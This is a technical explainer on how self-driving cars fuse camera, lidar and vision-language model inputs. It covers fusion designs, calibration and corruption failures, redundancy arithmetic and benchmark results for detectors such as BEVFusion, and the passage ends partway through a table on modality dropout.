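# How reliably self-driving cars combine cameras, lidar and language models

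## How a driving system combines cameras, lidar and language

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. Many times a second, the software estimates what surrounds the car, predicts where other road users will go, and chooses a path for the next few seconds. It uses data from sensors on the car. Nearly every design has cameras, many have lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and designs often include radar. Since about 2023, developers have also been adding large pretrained models that take in images and produce text, hoping that the models' broad general knowledge will help them handle road scenes that are rare in driving data.

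Engineers call each kind of input a modality. Fusion means combining several modalities into one estimate or decision. The usual argument for fusion, given in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), is that different sensors cover different aspects of the world and that readings of the same object from several sensors can be checked against one another. Such checks work only if the sensors do not all fail at once.

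### What each sensor measures

A camera collects light during an exposure and records brightness and colour at each pixel, but not distance. In the simplest camera model, a point at sideways position X and distance Z appears in the image at x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length. A single image does not give enough information to recover Z. For example, an adult 1.7 metres tall at 30 metres and a child 85 centimetres tall at 15 metres appear the same height in the image, so software has to estimate distance from other cues. A camera can capture lettering, brake lights and the colour of a traffic signal if the light is neither too dim nor too bright.

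A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time, about 200 nanoseconds for a person 30 metres away. The measurements form a point cloud, a set of 3D positions. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but red and green traffic lights produce the same points. Surfaces that absorb the pulse or reflect it away like a mirror return little light. The points also thin out with distance. A person twice as far away spans half the angle in each direction, so roughly a quarter as many pulses hit them. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed. It keeps working in fog and rain but gives only a coarse idea of shape.

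### One pedestrian at dusk, three kinds of fusion

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h at dusk, and a pedestrian in a dark coat is crossing 30 metres ahead. The car will cover that distance in a little over two seconds. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists pedestrian crossings in low light among the critical events that driving datasets rarely capture, so the car's networks were trained on few examples. In this case, the camera image shows a dim, low-contrast smudge, and the lidar point cloud contains a few dozen points in a narrow upright cluster that could equally be a post.

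**Early fusion** joins the raw data. Using the calibration (the measured position and angle of each sensor relative to the other), the software projects every lidar point into the image and gives it the colour of the pixel where it lands. One network then receives the pedestrian as an upright cluster of nearly black points. Because the software has not discarded any data yet, the network can use both the smudge in the image and the lidar cluster as evidence. However, early fusion has to process a lot of data and is very sensitive to calibration errors. If the camera has turned by one degree since the last calibration, the points at 30 metres land half a metre off, about the width of a person, and many of the pedestrian's points get the colour of the road instead of the coat.

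**Deep fusion** joins learned features. A separate network for each sensor turns raw data into lists of numbers that encode patterns such as edges or shapes, and the software then places both sets in a common frame. *TriLICT* (2026), a paper on labelling road scenes point by point, describes this level of fusion as the dominant one. The common frame is often a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a top-down map of the ground around the car, as in the fusion network BEVFusion. Lidar features can be assigned directly to grid cells because the points already have 3D positions. Camera features need a distance first, so the network either estimates a depth for each pixel and projects outwards, or lets each grid cell gather evidence from the parts of the images where it would appear. If the depth is accurate, a weak hint of a coat from the camera and a weak hint of something upright from the lidar can end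 up in the same cell, and the rest of the network has learned that the pair usually means a person. If the depth estimate is four metres out, the hints fall into different cells and each stays weak.

In **late fusion**, a camera detector and a lidar detector run separately, and a last step merges their lists of detected objects. If the camera detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.35, the lidar detector gives 0.40, and both discard anything under 0.5, neither list includes the pedestrian, although each sensor had evidence of a person. Lower thresholds would help here but would produce more false alarms elsewhere. Because the detectors are separate, engineers can test each one alone, and a ruined image cannot corrupt the lidar detector's bounding boxes.

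Gammelli and colleagues recommend fusing sensor data in a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid within one vehicle, exchanging finished detections between vehicles, and keeping a raw-data path only where the safety argument depends on it, such as for emergency braking. This is sensible advice, but it sends most of the evidence through a single network.

### Where a language model enters

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox, contrasts this with the older practice of training one network per task on hand-labelled examples. Those networks degrade on events the examples hardly cover. A large language model is a foundation model for text. It generates an answer in small pieces called tokens, each conditioned on all the earlier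 ones. *Foundation models for autonomous driving* (Fourati, Jaafar and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "blind" to visuals. A vision-language model (VLM) adds an image encoder and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs driving actions or a trajectory, the series of positions the car should pass through.

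The way a model outputs its trajectory affects its speed. *Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Oksuz, Buburuzan and colleagues, 2025), a Bosch review of 37 methods, gives the example of a model that writes the point "1.54,0.21" one character at a time, which takes nine passes through the network for a single position. Other designs give the model a vocabulary of ready-made movements, 2,048 in one case, or attach a small extra network that outputs the path as numbers in a single pass.

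Such a model can enter a driving system in three places.

The pretrained image encoder from a vision-language model (VLM) can be used inside fusion, where it supplies the camera features for the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid and produces no text. Developers use it to get a better response to unfamiliar objects. One known weakness is geometry. Oksuz and colleagues note that off-the-shelf VLMs generally have no training on 3D perception, and some developers use an encoder built for BEV instead.

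A VLM can also run as a slower second channel beside the main system. A conventional planner runs at full speed, while the VLM processes the scene less often and passes on a description, a suggested trajectory or a coarse instruction such as "slow down". Waymo's robotaxis have two channels of roughly this kind. Some developers use the VLM only to train the fast planner and leave it out of the car, which removes the delay but also means the planner gets no new advice while driving. Oksuz and colleagues measured the delay in a test of SimLingo, a fairly small driving model with a billion parameters. On an Nvidia A4500 graphics card, it processed 3.6 frames per second without written reasoning, but only 0.8 when it first wrote two or three short sentences about what to do and why. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres per decision at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one. Faster chips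 shorten both distances, but the ratio between them comes from the extra tokens. The benefit was modest. SimLingo's developers reported that reasoning raised its driving score on a simulator benchmark from 84.4 to 85.1 and its rate of completed scenarios from 64.8% to 67.3%.

A language model can act as the whole driver, taking in sensor data and producing a trajectory that an ordinary controller converts into steering, throttle and brake. Of the 22 models of this type that Oksuz and colleagues tabulate, only two, DriveMLM and LMDrive, use lidar. The rest use cameras, sometimes a single front camera. So most published designs of this type have no lidar measurements to check the language model's output against.

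### Four failures

**Misalignment** is a mismatch between modalities in place or time. The one-degree camera error above is a mismatch in place. As an example of a mismatch in time, Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar reading taken at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030. If software records the arrival time instead, the reading is dated 30 milliseconds late, and at 50 km/h the car moves 42 centimetres in that time. A language channel that needs 1.25 seconds per answer creates a much larger mismatch. By the time it reports that no one is crossing, a pedestrian may have taken two steps into the lane. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that fusion-based driving systems reacted more to a deflected or displaced lidar than to a misaligned camera, because the fusion step could use lidar data to correct the camera but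 had less data to correct the lidar.

The effect of **a degraded input that is still trusted** is easiest to see in classical fusion, which weights each reading by the inverse of its variance (its typical error, squared). Suppose the lidar places a pedestrian at 30 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and the camera places the pedestrian at 33 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. The lidar reading then gets 400 times as much weight, and the fused distance is 30.01 metres. If a fault shifts the lidar reading to 45 metres while its stated error stays at 0.1 metres, the fused distance becomes 44.97 metres, and the planner places the pedestrian about 15 metres too far away.

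A standard check squares the difference between the two readings (12 metres) and divides it by the sum of their variances (4.01), which gives about 36. If both error figures were right, the result would exceed 6.6 only once in a hundred times. The software can therefore detect that something is wrong, but from two readings alone it cannot tell which one is at fault. Gammelli and colleagues describe how a filter handles a camera in heavy rain. When the camera's readings keep failing the check, the filter raises the camera's stated error and relies more on radar, then restores the camera's weight when the rain stops. A deep fusion network usually has no stated error to raise. Its weighting is set by learned parameters, and if the training data were mostly clean, it may never have learned to discount a bad sensor.

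**A language answer without grounding** does not depend on what the sensors show, though it may still be correct. If asked whether to slow down near a crossing at dusk, a model can answer "yes, a pedestrian may step out" from general knowledge of crossings, and it would give the same answer with the camera unplugged. Ordinary scoring marks that answer as correct. Oksuz and colleagues show OpenAI's GPT-4o handling three difficult driving scenes very well with no special training, including one with a misleading prompt, but three chosen scenes cannot establish how often an answer depends on the image.

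**Failure propagation** is the passage of an error from one part of the system into later parts and finally into the car's motion. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe an example in which a developer adds a foundation model without checking its output against other sensors, the model generates "ghost objects" or misreads a sign, and the car brakes for nothing or swerves. They inferred this sequence from the literature, not from a crash. Errors are easier to see in a modular system, which passes explicit lists between perception, prediction and planning, so an engineer can inspect a list and notice that a pedestrian is missing. An end-to-end system passes learned features, so the trajectory is often the first readable sign of an error.

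### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is why using two sensors looks attractive.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that hits both at the same moment. With p the miss rate of each sensor and β the shared fraction, the chance that both miss is

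βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, and the second is under one in a million. Shared causes therefore make the joint miss rate about 50 times higher than it would be if the sensors failed independently. Even if shared causes accounted for only one miss in 1,000, the joint rate would be double the independent figure. If each sensor's miss rate fell tenfold, the joint rate would fall a hundredfold under independence, but only tenfold, to one in 200,000, with 5% of misses still shared.

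The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement, but shared causes of sensor failure are not hard to find. Strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at the same time, and *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* found significantly more safety violations when it did. Software can also affect both sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to frozen frames and delays that corrupt data before fusion, and a second sensor gives no protection against these if both streams pass through the same faulty code.

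Both sensors can also miss the same object without a common fault. If 1% of objects are hard to detect (far off, half hidden, dark), and each sensor misses a tenth of those and none of the others, each sensor's overall miss rate is still one in 1,000. Even if the two sensors miss hard objects independently of each other, both miss 1% × 10% × 10% of all objects, which is one in 10,000. The object's difficulty is a shared cause of these misses, and the pedestrian at dusk may well be hard for both sensors to detect.

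Separate networks do not guarantee independent errors either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested this with networks that viewed 3D models of handwritten digits from different directions, and concluded that independence "cannot be taken simply for granted" even with different sources of data. According to the paper, these findings do not carry over directly to cameras and lidars, whose physics differ far more than two views of one shape do.

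Designers have responded by trying to build in that independence. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a system which merges camera, radar and lidar into one channel has overlapping fields of view but no independence, and that a car should have two channels, each able to drive safely by itself. Mud on the front camera would then disable only one channel. The paper also raises the question of whether a sensor has failed if it detects an object in 59 frames out of 60, or if it misses an object a mile away. The value of p, and so the whole calculation, depends on the answer.

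*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It runs a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded frames, then counts the labelled objects found by both, by the camera alone, by the lidar alone, and by neither. If the detectors' misses were independent, the fraction of objects found by neither would be about the product of the two miss rates. Any excess over that measures how much the detectors tend to miss the same objects.

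Ignoring shared errors also makes the software overconfident. If two distance readings each have a typical error of 1 metre, the classical formula gives their average a typical error of 0.71 metres. But if both readings contain the same error, the average still has a typical error of 1 metre. Gammelli and colleagues describe a more conservative method, covariance intersection, which requires no assumptions about how the errors relate but produces a less precise estimate.

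### The measures

Two scores for 3D object detection come from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Mean average precision (mAP) is based on precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that are reported. Varying the detector's confidence threshold trades one against the other, and average precision summarises the resulting curve of precision against recall. nuScenes counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, measured along the ground. mAP is the mean over four such distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten classes of object.

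The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives mAP half the weight. The other half comes from five errors measured on correctly matched objects: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is standing or moving). Each error is capped at 1 and subtracted from 1, so NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of the five results) / 10. Papers usually print both scores as percentages, and higher is better.

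Both are averages, so they work well for comparing detectors but poorly for assessing rare dangers. If pedestrians at dusk made up 1% of all pedestrians in the test set, a detector that missed every one of them would lose about one point in the pedestrian class. Because mAP averages ten classes, the detector would lose only about a tenth of a point of mAP.

The most common open-loop measure of planning is the distance in metres between where the plan puts the car and where the human driver actually went, typically one, two and three seconds ahead. A smaller distance is generally better, but braking for a pedestrian and steering round them may be equally safe, and only one matches the recording. Research groups also calculate the distance differently. Some average it over all the moments up to three seconds, while others take it at three seconds alone, so numbers from different papers are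 often not comparable.

Collision rate is the share of plans, or of whole drives, in which the car hits something. In an open-loop test, the other road users follow the recording regardless of the plan, and a collision means the planned path overlaps one of them. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the car follows its plan, so a small early error can grow, or the system can recover from it.

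## Camera and lidar that disagree about position: BEVFusion with shifted sensors

BEVFusion is a neural network that detects objects in 3D from camera images and lidar points. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) described the design and released the code. Other research groups have often built on it, so several have measured what happens when its sensors shift.

### From pixels to boxes

The network takes six camera images, shrinks each to 704 by 256 pixels and runs an image encoder over it. Each image becomes a grid of 88 by 32 feature cells, one for every eight-by-eight block of pixels. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing that part of the image, but not its distance from the camera.

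To estimate distance, the network divides the range from 1 to 60 metres into 118 half-metre steps and gives each step a probability for each cell. It then places a copy of the cell's features at each of the 118 points along the line of sight, multiplied by the probability of that distance. If a cell covers part of a pedestrian and the network gives 30 metres a probability of 0.6, 60% of the weight goes to the point 30 metres away and the rest is spread over nearer and farther points. The six cameras produce about two million points per frame.

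The network then places these points in a BEV grid with squares 0.4 metres on a side and sums the features in each square. A lidar encoder turns the laser points into a second grid covering the same ground. The network stacks the two grids and runs convolutional layers over them, which compute each square's new value from the square and its neighbours. Liu and colleagues added these layers because errors in the estimated depth leave the two grids slightly misaligned. Finally, one output gives a heatmap for each class of object, with peaks at the objects' centres, and others give size, heading and speed.

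In a short training run on nuScenes, the fused model scored 66.4 mAP, compared with 57.6 for its lidar half alone and 33.3 for its camera half alone.

### Where calibration enters

Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphBEV++*, give the formula that links a lidar point to a pixel. Leaving out a factor for the shrinking of the image, it is

z · (u, v, 1) = K · (R · P + T)

P is the point's 3D position as measured by the lidar. R and T are the rotation and shift that convert lidar coordinates into camera coordinates, together called the extrinsic calibration, or extrinsics. K contains the camera's properties, mainly its focal length. Dividing by the depth z gives the pixel (u, v).

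BEVFusion mostly needs the reverse, from a pixel and a depth to a place on the ground:

P = R⁻¹ · (z · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1) − T)

Liu and colleagues assumed that the calibration stays fixed, so they computed the grid square for each of the two million points once and reused the results for every frame, which cut the time for this step from 17 milliseconds to 4. If a camera later turns, its features still land in the old squares.

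According to Song and colleagues, BEVFusion also uses the calibration to project lidar points into the images, which helps it estimate depth. If the extrinsics are wrong, a pixel receives the depth of whatever is next to it, so its features are placed at the wrong distance as well as in the wrong direction.

### What one degree does

When a camera is turned by 1°, the error on the ground grows with distance. At 50 metres it is 50 × tan 1°, or 0.87 metres, a little over two squares of the grid. In the image, with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, the shift is 1,250 × tan 1°, or about 22 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans only 12.5 pixels at 50 metres, so all of their lidar points land on the background. At 10 metres the same pedestrian is about 62 pixels wide, and roughly two-thirds of the points still land on them.

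A camera that has moved without turning causes the opposite pattern. A 10-centimetre shift moves points that are 5 metres away by 25 pixels, but points that are 50 metres away by only 2.5 pixels.

Delay also produces offsets. If the camera image is 100 milliseconds older than the lidar scan, a car crossing at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 1.5 metres, or nearly four squares, further along in the lidar scan.

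Vibration, temperature changes and stress on the mounts all cause calibration to drift. *MambaFusion* (2026) gives 0.5° as a realistic error in the field, which shifts a point 50 metres away by 0.44 metres, or 11 pixels in the image. At that level, the fusion network in the same study kept 96.7% of its clean performance without special protection, and 98.1% with a module that realigns camera and lidar features. The module's benefit grew to 6.5 NDS points at 2°. Many published tests go up to 5°, and nearly all of them shift the sensors only in software. The largest losses in these tests probably apply to sensors that have been knocked out of place rather than to gradual drift.

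### Worse than lidar alone

In 2023 Dong and colleagues released nuScenes-C, a copy of the nuScenes validation recordings with 27 kinds of artificial damage, including misalignment between camera and lidar. When Song and colleagues tested BEVFusion on it, misalignment lowered its score from 68.5 to 60.8 mAP, averaged over five strengths. TransFusion-L, which uses only lidar, does better at 65.1. The comparison depends on the choice of lidar detector, since BEVFusion's own lidar half scored only 57.6 in its short training run.

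Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) used one network for both cases in *SB-BEVFUSION*, which allows a closer comparison. They retrained the later layers of BEVFusion to accept lidar, camera or both, and averaged the two grids where the original stacks them. The network scored 69.7 NDS with both sensors and 69.6 with lidar alone. With both sensors, it scored 59.2 at the mildest of three levels of spatial misalignment and 44.1 at the strongest. These scores suggest that switching off the camera would recover about ten points even in the mildest case. Part of that gap may be an artefact, though, because a lidar-only detector would also score lower if the benchmark displaces the lidar points relative to the labelled objects.

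Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026), in *UP-Fuse*, found the same problem in panoptic segmentation. In this task, the network gives every lidar point a class and, for countable things such as cars, assigns it to an individual object. The score, panoptic quality (PQ), combines how many objects the network finds with how well it outlines them. The team rotated the extrinsics by up to 5° at test time. At 5°, the score of IAL, the strongest earlier method, fell from 80.1 to 71.8, below the 77.0 it scores without a camera. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, puts the losses of leading panoptic methods under sensor failure and calibration drift at 5 to 16 points.

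A fused network could in principle match its own lidar half by ignoring the camera. It probably does worse because it learned how much to rely on the camera from well-calibrated recordings, where an upright lidar cluster with no camera features of a person in the same square was usually a post. After the camera turns, a distant pedestrian's camera features land two squares away from the lidar cluster, so the cluster looks like a post. A lidar-only network doesn't use camera features, so the shift doesn't affect it.

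The convolutional layers can compensate for offsets about as large as those in their training data, but they haven't been trained on larger ones. The network also gives no warning of the misalignment. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, point out that a system relying on an outdated calibration carries the error into every later output without any sign of it.

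### Networks that tolerate a shift

One simple remedy is to train on misaligned data. Song and colleagues tried this with two end-to-end driving networks, UniAD and FusionAD. Both performed better under strong misalignment but noticeably worse when the calibration was correct.

Song's group proposed another approach in 2024 with GraphBEV, the predecessor of GraphBEV++. It gives each pixel the depth of the lidar point that projects there, plus the depths of that point's eight nearest neighbours in the image, so the correct depth is probably among them. A second module estimates how far the camera and lidar grids are misaligned and corrects for it. On the nuScenes-C misalignment test, GraphBEV fell from 70.1 to 69.1 mAP and GraphBEV++ from 70.7 to 69.3, by far the smallest losses in the comparison. However, the second module trains on random offsets between the grids, so the test was closer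 to its training conditions than to BEVFusion's.

UP-Fuse gives camera features less weight when they are more uncertain. During training, Mohan and colleagues ran each image through the encoder twice, once clean and once with damage such as fog, glare or a blank frame. A small network learned to predict how much the damage had changed the features. While the car is driving, the network converts its prediction into an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the camera features by one minus that value.

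At 5° of rotation, UP-Fuse lost 4.4 points, about half as many as IAL, and scored 76.3. That is above its own lidar-only version, at 74.9, but slightly below IAL without a camera. Mohan and colleagues credit the uncertainty estimate, though it is not obvious why it should help here, since a rotation leaves the image undamaged and only changes where its features land. The team checked the estimate against five kinds of image damage, none of them a rotation. UP-Fuse also samples camera features from several nearby positions, which may explain some of the tolerance. It does not correct the extrinsics, so under severe misalignment it can at best match lidar alone.

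### Grace-BEV

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, began with a more extreme failure. When they removed all lidar data, BEVFusion scored 0.0 mAP, although all six cameras still worked. Their remedy, Grace-BEV, builds the camera's grid twice. Expert A uses lidar points to guide the placing of image features, and Expert B uses the images alone. A small network called TrustGate takes the average and the maximum of each lidar feature over the whole grid and turns them into one number per frame, α, between 0 and 1:

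camera grid = α × (Expert A) + (1 − α) × (Expert B)

A second module, the FailSafe Fusion Block, stacks this mixture with the lidar grid and multiplies every value by a weight between 0 and 1 that it computes from the stack.

Training has three stages. Expert B first learns to work without lidar. TrustGate and the fusion block then train while the encoders and Expert B stay fixed, and finally everything trains together. In the last two stages, a quarter of the examples have no lidar points and another quarter have blank images. The staging matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole system at once, it scored 41.6 mAP on clean data and 4.8 without lidar, far below the results of the staged version:

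| Test (mAP) | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Lidar limited to 120° | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 63.6 |

The extra parts add 1.2 million parameters to a network of 40.8 million and cause almost no delay. Zhang and colleagues also fitted Grace-BEV to GraphBEV and to an unrelated network also called BEVFusion, with similar gains. In simulated fog, snow, rain, glare and darkness, it raised the scores of all three detectors by 1 to 7 points. The score without lidar was 32.8, almost the same as their camera-only detector's 32.6, so Grace-BEV recovers what the cameras can contribute but doesn't add to it.

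The average α fell from 0.81 on clean data to about 0.49 with no lidar. Zhang and colleagues caution against reading α as a measure of how much the model relies on the lidar. Training tuned α only to improve detection, and the lidar grid reaches the fusion block whatever the value of α.

The figure of 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. With no lidar points, TrustGate should receive the same input in every frame and so produce about the same α each time. If that α is about 0.49, fixing it at 0.5 should give nearly the same score. But the score without lidar was 24.1 with α fixed at 0.5, against 32.8 with TrustGate and 31.6 with Expert B alone.

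Zhang and colleagues tested misalignment by rotating and shifting the sensors relative to each other by ±1° and 0.1 metres, ±2° and 0.2 metres, and ±5° and 0.5 metres. At a distance of 50 metres, the rotation alone moves a point by 0.87, 1.75 and 4.4 metres. In a second test, they delayed one sensor by one, two or three frames. They plotted the scores from both tests without giving the numbers, and report that Grace-BEV scored higher than plain BEVFusion throughout.

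This is weaker evidence than the table, because Grace-BEV starts 1.4 points ahead on clean data and could stay ahead without any protection against misalignment. TrustGate is also unlikely to help much, because its only input is a summary of the lidar features, which a turned camera does not change. A late lidar scan hardly changes the summary either, because averaging over the whole grid discards position. α should therefore stay near 0.81, and the mixture would still favour Expert A, which depends most on the calibration. Any protection would have to come from the fusion block or the training.

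### Recalibrating on the road

The alternative is to correct the extrinsics while the car drives. *NCGR* (2026) traces this work from RegNet (2017) through CalibNet (2018) and LCCNet (2021) to BEVCalib (2025). These networks estimate the correction from images and point clouds. Such networks usually run as a separate stage before detection, so any error they leave passes into the detector.

Those leftover errors can be large. *CalibBEV* (2026) aligns camera and lidar features in a BEV grid. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, it reduced the average rotation error by 0.63° compared with the previous best method. The earlier method's average error must therefore have been at least 0.63°, which is more than the 0.5° drift it would need to correct. However, this test is much harder than correcting drift, because the starting position can be off by up to 10 metres and the heading by any angle.

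Ma and Yan tested small calibration errors on 27 drives from the Argoverse 2 dataset. Their solver finds places where the lidar depth jumps, such as the side of a parked van, and adjusts the extrinsics (the estimated position and rotation of one sensor relative to the other) until these places line up with edges in the front camera's image. The solver increased the average rotation error from 1.25° to 6.24°. When they started it from the true calibration, it moved to an incorrect one.

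The solver went wrong because outdoor images are full of edges that have nothing to do with depth, such as shadows, leaves and road texture. In 93% of the mild cases that Ma and Yan examined, the solver found a wrong position that matched the edges better than the right one did. Combining 20 frames reduced large rotation errors of 5° to 10° by 2.52° on average, which left most of the rotation error in place, and it increased the position error by 17.7 centimetres.

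A car could still benefit if it knew which corrections to accept. Ma and Yan's confidence score looked adequate when they pooled mild and severe cases, but mainly because it was higher for severe ones. Within either group, it was too weak to pass the threshold they had set in advance. In their final test, on 15 drives, the cautious rule accepted no corrections, while accepting every correction made the estimate of the car's path worse. They used a classical solver and one camera, so a learned method may do better. A sensible first test for any correction method would be to start from a correct calibration and check that the method leaves it unchanged.

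Correcting the extrinsics cannot repair a timing error, so Ma and Yan left timing errors out of their tests. The extrinsics are one rotation and one shift for the whole scene. Once the software has allowed for the vehicle's own movement, a delay of 100 milliseconds displaces a car crossing at 15 m/s by 1.5 metres sideways, an oncoming car at the same speed by 1.5 metres along the road, and a parked car not at all. No single rotation and shift fits all three. A solver running on such a scene might even fit the moving traffic and make a good calibration worse.

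Accurate timestamps help correct the part of the error caused by the vehicle's own motion. Ma and Yan used the vehicle's recorded position to correct for a gap of about 10 milliseconds between lidar and camera, during which a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s moves 15 centimetres. Correcting for the motion of other road users also requires their speeds, which the software has to estimate from the same sensors. Essl and colleagues found that uncorrected delays lowered BEVFusion's score from 70.3 NDS to 62.8, 53.9 and 46.8 at three levels of temporal misalignment. They tried four other ways of combining the camera and lidar grids, and none raised these scores by more than about a point.

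## A sensor that is damaged but still trusted: corruption benchmarks and repairs

When a sensor shifts out of position, the car maps its accurate measurements to the wrong locations. Fog, mud on the lens or a failing component can also corrupt the measurements of a correctly positioned sensor.

A missing sensor is fairly easy to handle. If a connector breaks, the data stop, and the software can switch to a mode that uses the remaining sensor. But damaged data keep arriving on time and in the usual format. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair Before You Fuse* that the encoders still turn such data into features of the expected shape, so the fusion step treats them as normal.

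Corrupted data from a sensor can hurt a detector more than losing the sensor. Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a detector designed to survive sensor failures, which sends each candidate object to a camera expert, a lidar expert or a joint one. It scored 71.2 mAP on clean nuScenes data, 42.4 without lidar, and 10.8 with lidar affected by simulated crosstalk (false points caused by another lidar's pulses). Crosstalk barely affects other detectors in published tests, where BEVFusion keeps 67.3 of its 68.5 mAP, so the collapse may be specific to MoME or to this simulation.

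### Weighting two distances by hand

Inverse-variance weighting, the classical method of fusing two readings, shows how this happens. Suppose the camera places a car at 40 metres with a typical error (σ) of 0.5 metres, and the lidar places it at 42 metres with a σ of 0.1. The weights are 1/0.5² = 4 and 1/0.1² = 100, so the fused distance is

(4 × 40 + 100 × 42) / (4 + 100) = 41.9 metres

Now fog droplets reflect the laser pulse early. The lidar reports 20 metres, and its stated σ stays at 0.1:

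(4 × 40 + 100 × 20) / (4 + 100) = 20.8 metres

The σ of the fused result is 1/√104, or about 0.1 metres, in both cases, because it depends only on the weights and not on the readings. The software therefore reports the same uncertainty for the wrong distance as for the right one.

If the software raised the lidar's σ to 2 metres, the lidar's weight would drop to 0.25 and the fused distance would be 38.8 metres. The lidar's true error is about ten times that σ, so even a poor estimate of reliability removes most of the damage. The harm comes from keeping a σ measured in clear weather.

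*MambaFusion* applies the same formula inside a neural network. Two small networks, one for the camera and one for the lidar, predict a variance for every square of the BEV grid, and the software weights the features accordingly. Training adjusts these variances to improve detection, while an extra term pulls each one towards 1, but it never compares them with the sensors' actual errors. MambaFusion scored 74.9 mAP on clean data, 74.6 with noisy camera images and 62.5 with the same type of noise in the lidar points.

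### MultiCorrupt's ten kinds of damage

Researchers need recordings with known damage to check whether a detector notices bad data. For *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered the nuScenes recordings in ten ways, each at three strengths, and released the code. Their measure of robustness, resistance ability, is the NDS on damaged data divided by the NDS on clean data, averaged over the three strengths. The table gives it as a percentage for BEVFusion and for CMT, the most robust of the five detectors they tested.

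| Damage | Sensor | Three strengths | BEVFusion | CMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Camera | Increasing image noise | 96.9 | 94.8 |
| Brightness | Camera | Increasing overexposure | 96.7 | 93.7 |
| Missing camera frames | Camera | 20%, 40%, 60% chance of loss | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Fewer points | Lidar | 70%, 80%, 90% removed at random | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| Fewer beams | Lidar | 16, 8, 4 of 32 beams left | 67.6 | 78.6 |
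| Fog | Both | Visibility 300, 150, 50 m | 75.2 | 80.6 |
| Snow | Both | 5, 35, 70 mm per hour | 77.4 | 83.3 |
| Motion blur | Both | Increasing jitter | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Spatial misalignment | Both | 1°, 2°, 3°, in 20%, 40%, 60% of data | 70.5 | 80.9 |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | 20%, 40%, 60% chance of a frozen frame | 74.2 | 78.8 |

Damage to the cameras alone lowered these two detectors' scores by about 6% at most. BEVFusion lost 13% of its NDS when lidar points were removed at random and 32% when whole beams were removed, even though random removal takes away more points at every strength. Random removal leaves a few points on most objects, whereas beam removal deletes whole rows of points, and a distant pedestrian can fit into the gap between the remaining rows.

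Beemelmanns and colleagues link the differences between detectors to their designs. TransFusion picks its candidate objects from the lidar points alone, and it kept only 63% of its NDS when beams were missing. DeepInteraction mixes camera and lidar features early and on equal terms, and it kept 58% in fog. CMT keeps camera and lidar features separate, and its developers also trained it with one sensor randomly missing. CMT has both advantages, so it is unclear from this comparison which one matters more.

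### Losing one sensor completely

*MambaFusion* reports results for total failure of each sensor. Without cameras, the network keeps 87.9% of its NDS and 85.2% of its mAP. Without lidar, it keeps 79.7% and 67.3%. NDS falls less than mAP because missed objects lower only the half of NDS that comes from mAP.

Losing lidar hurts a fused detector more than losing cameras, partly because of how mAP treats distance errors. It tolerates position errors of 4 metres at most, so a camera network that recognises a car but places it 6 metres too far away is counted as missing the car and reporting a false one. A detector left with only lidar still measures distance directly and mainly loses the cues that tell one upright cluster from another. Those cues matter more at long range, where lidar returns are sparse. BEVFusion's advantage over its own lidar half is 1.4 points within 20 metres of the self-driving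 car and 7.3 points beyond 30 metres, so the modest average loss without cameras understates the loss at long range.

Training is the other part. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *UniBEV*, tested modality dropout, which means hiding one sensor's features in some of the training examples. Their detector, UniBEV, sees only one sensor in half of its examples. They varied which sensor that was:

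| Single-sensor examples in training | Both sensors (mAP) | Lidar only (mAP) | Cameras only (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| Half and half | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| All lidar | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

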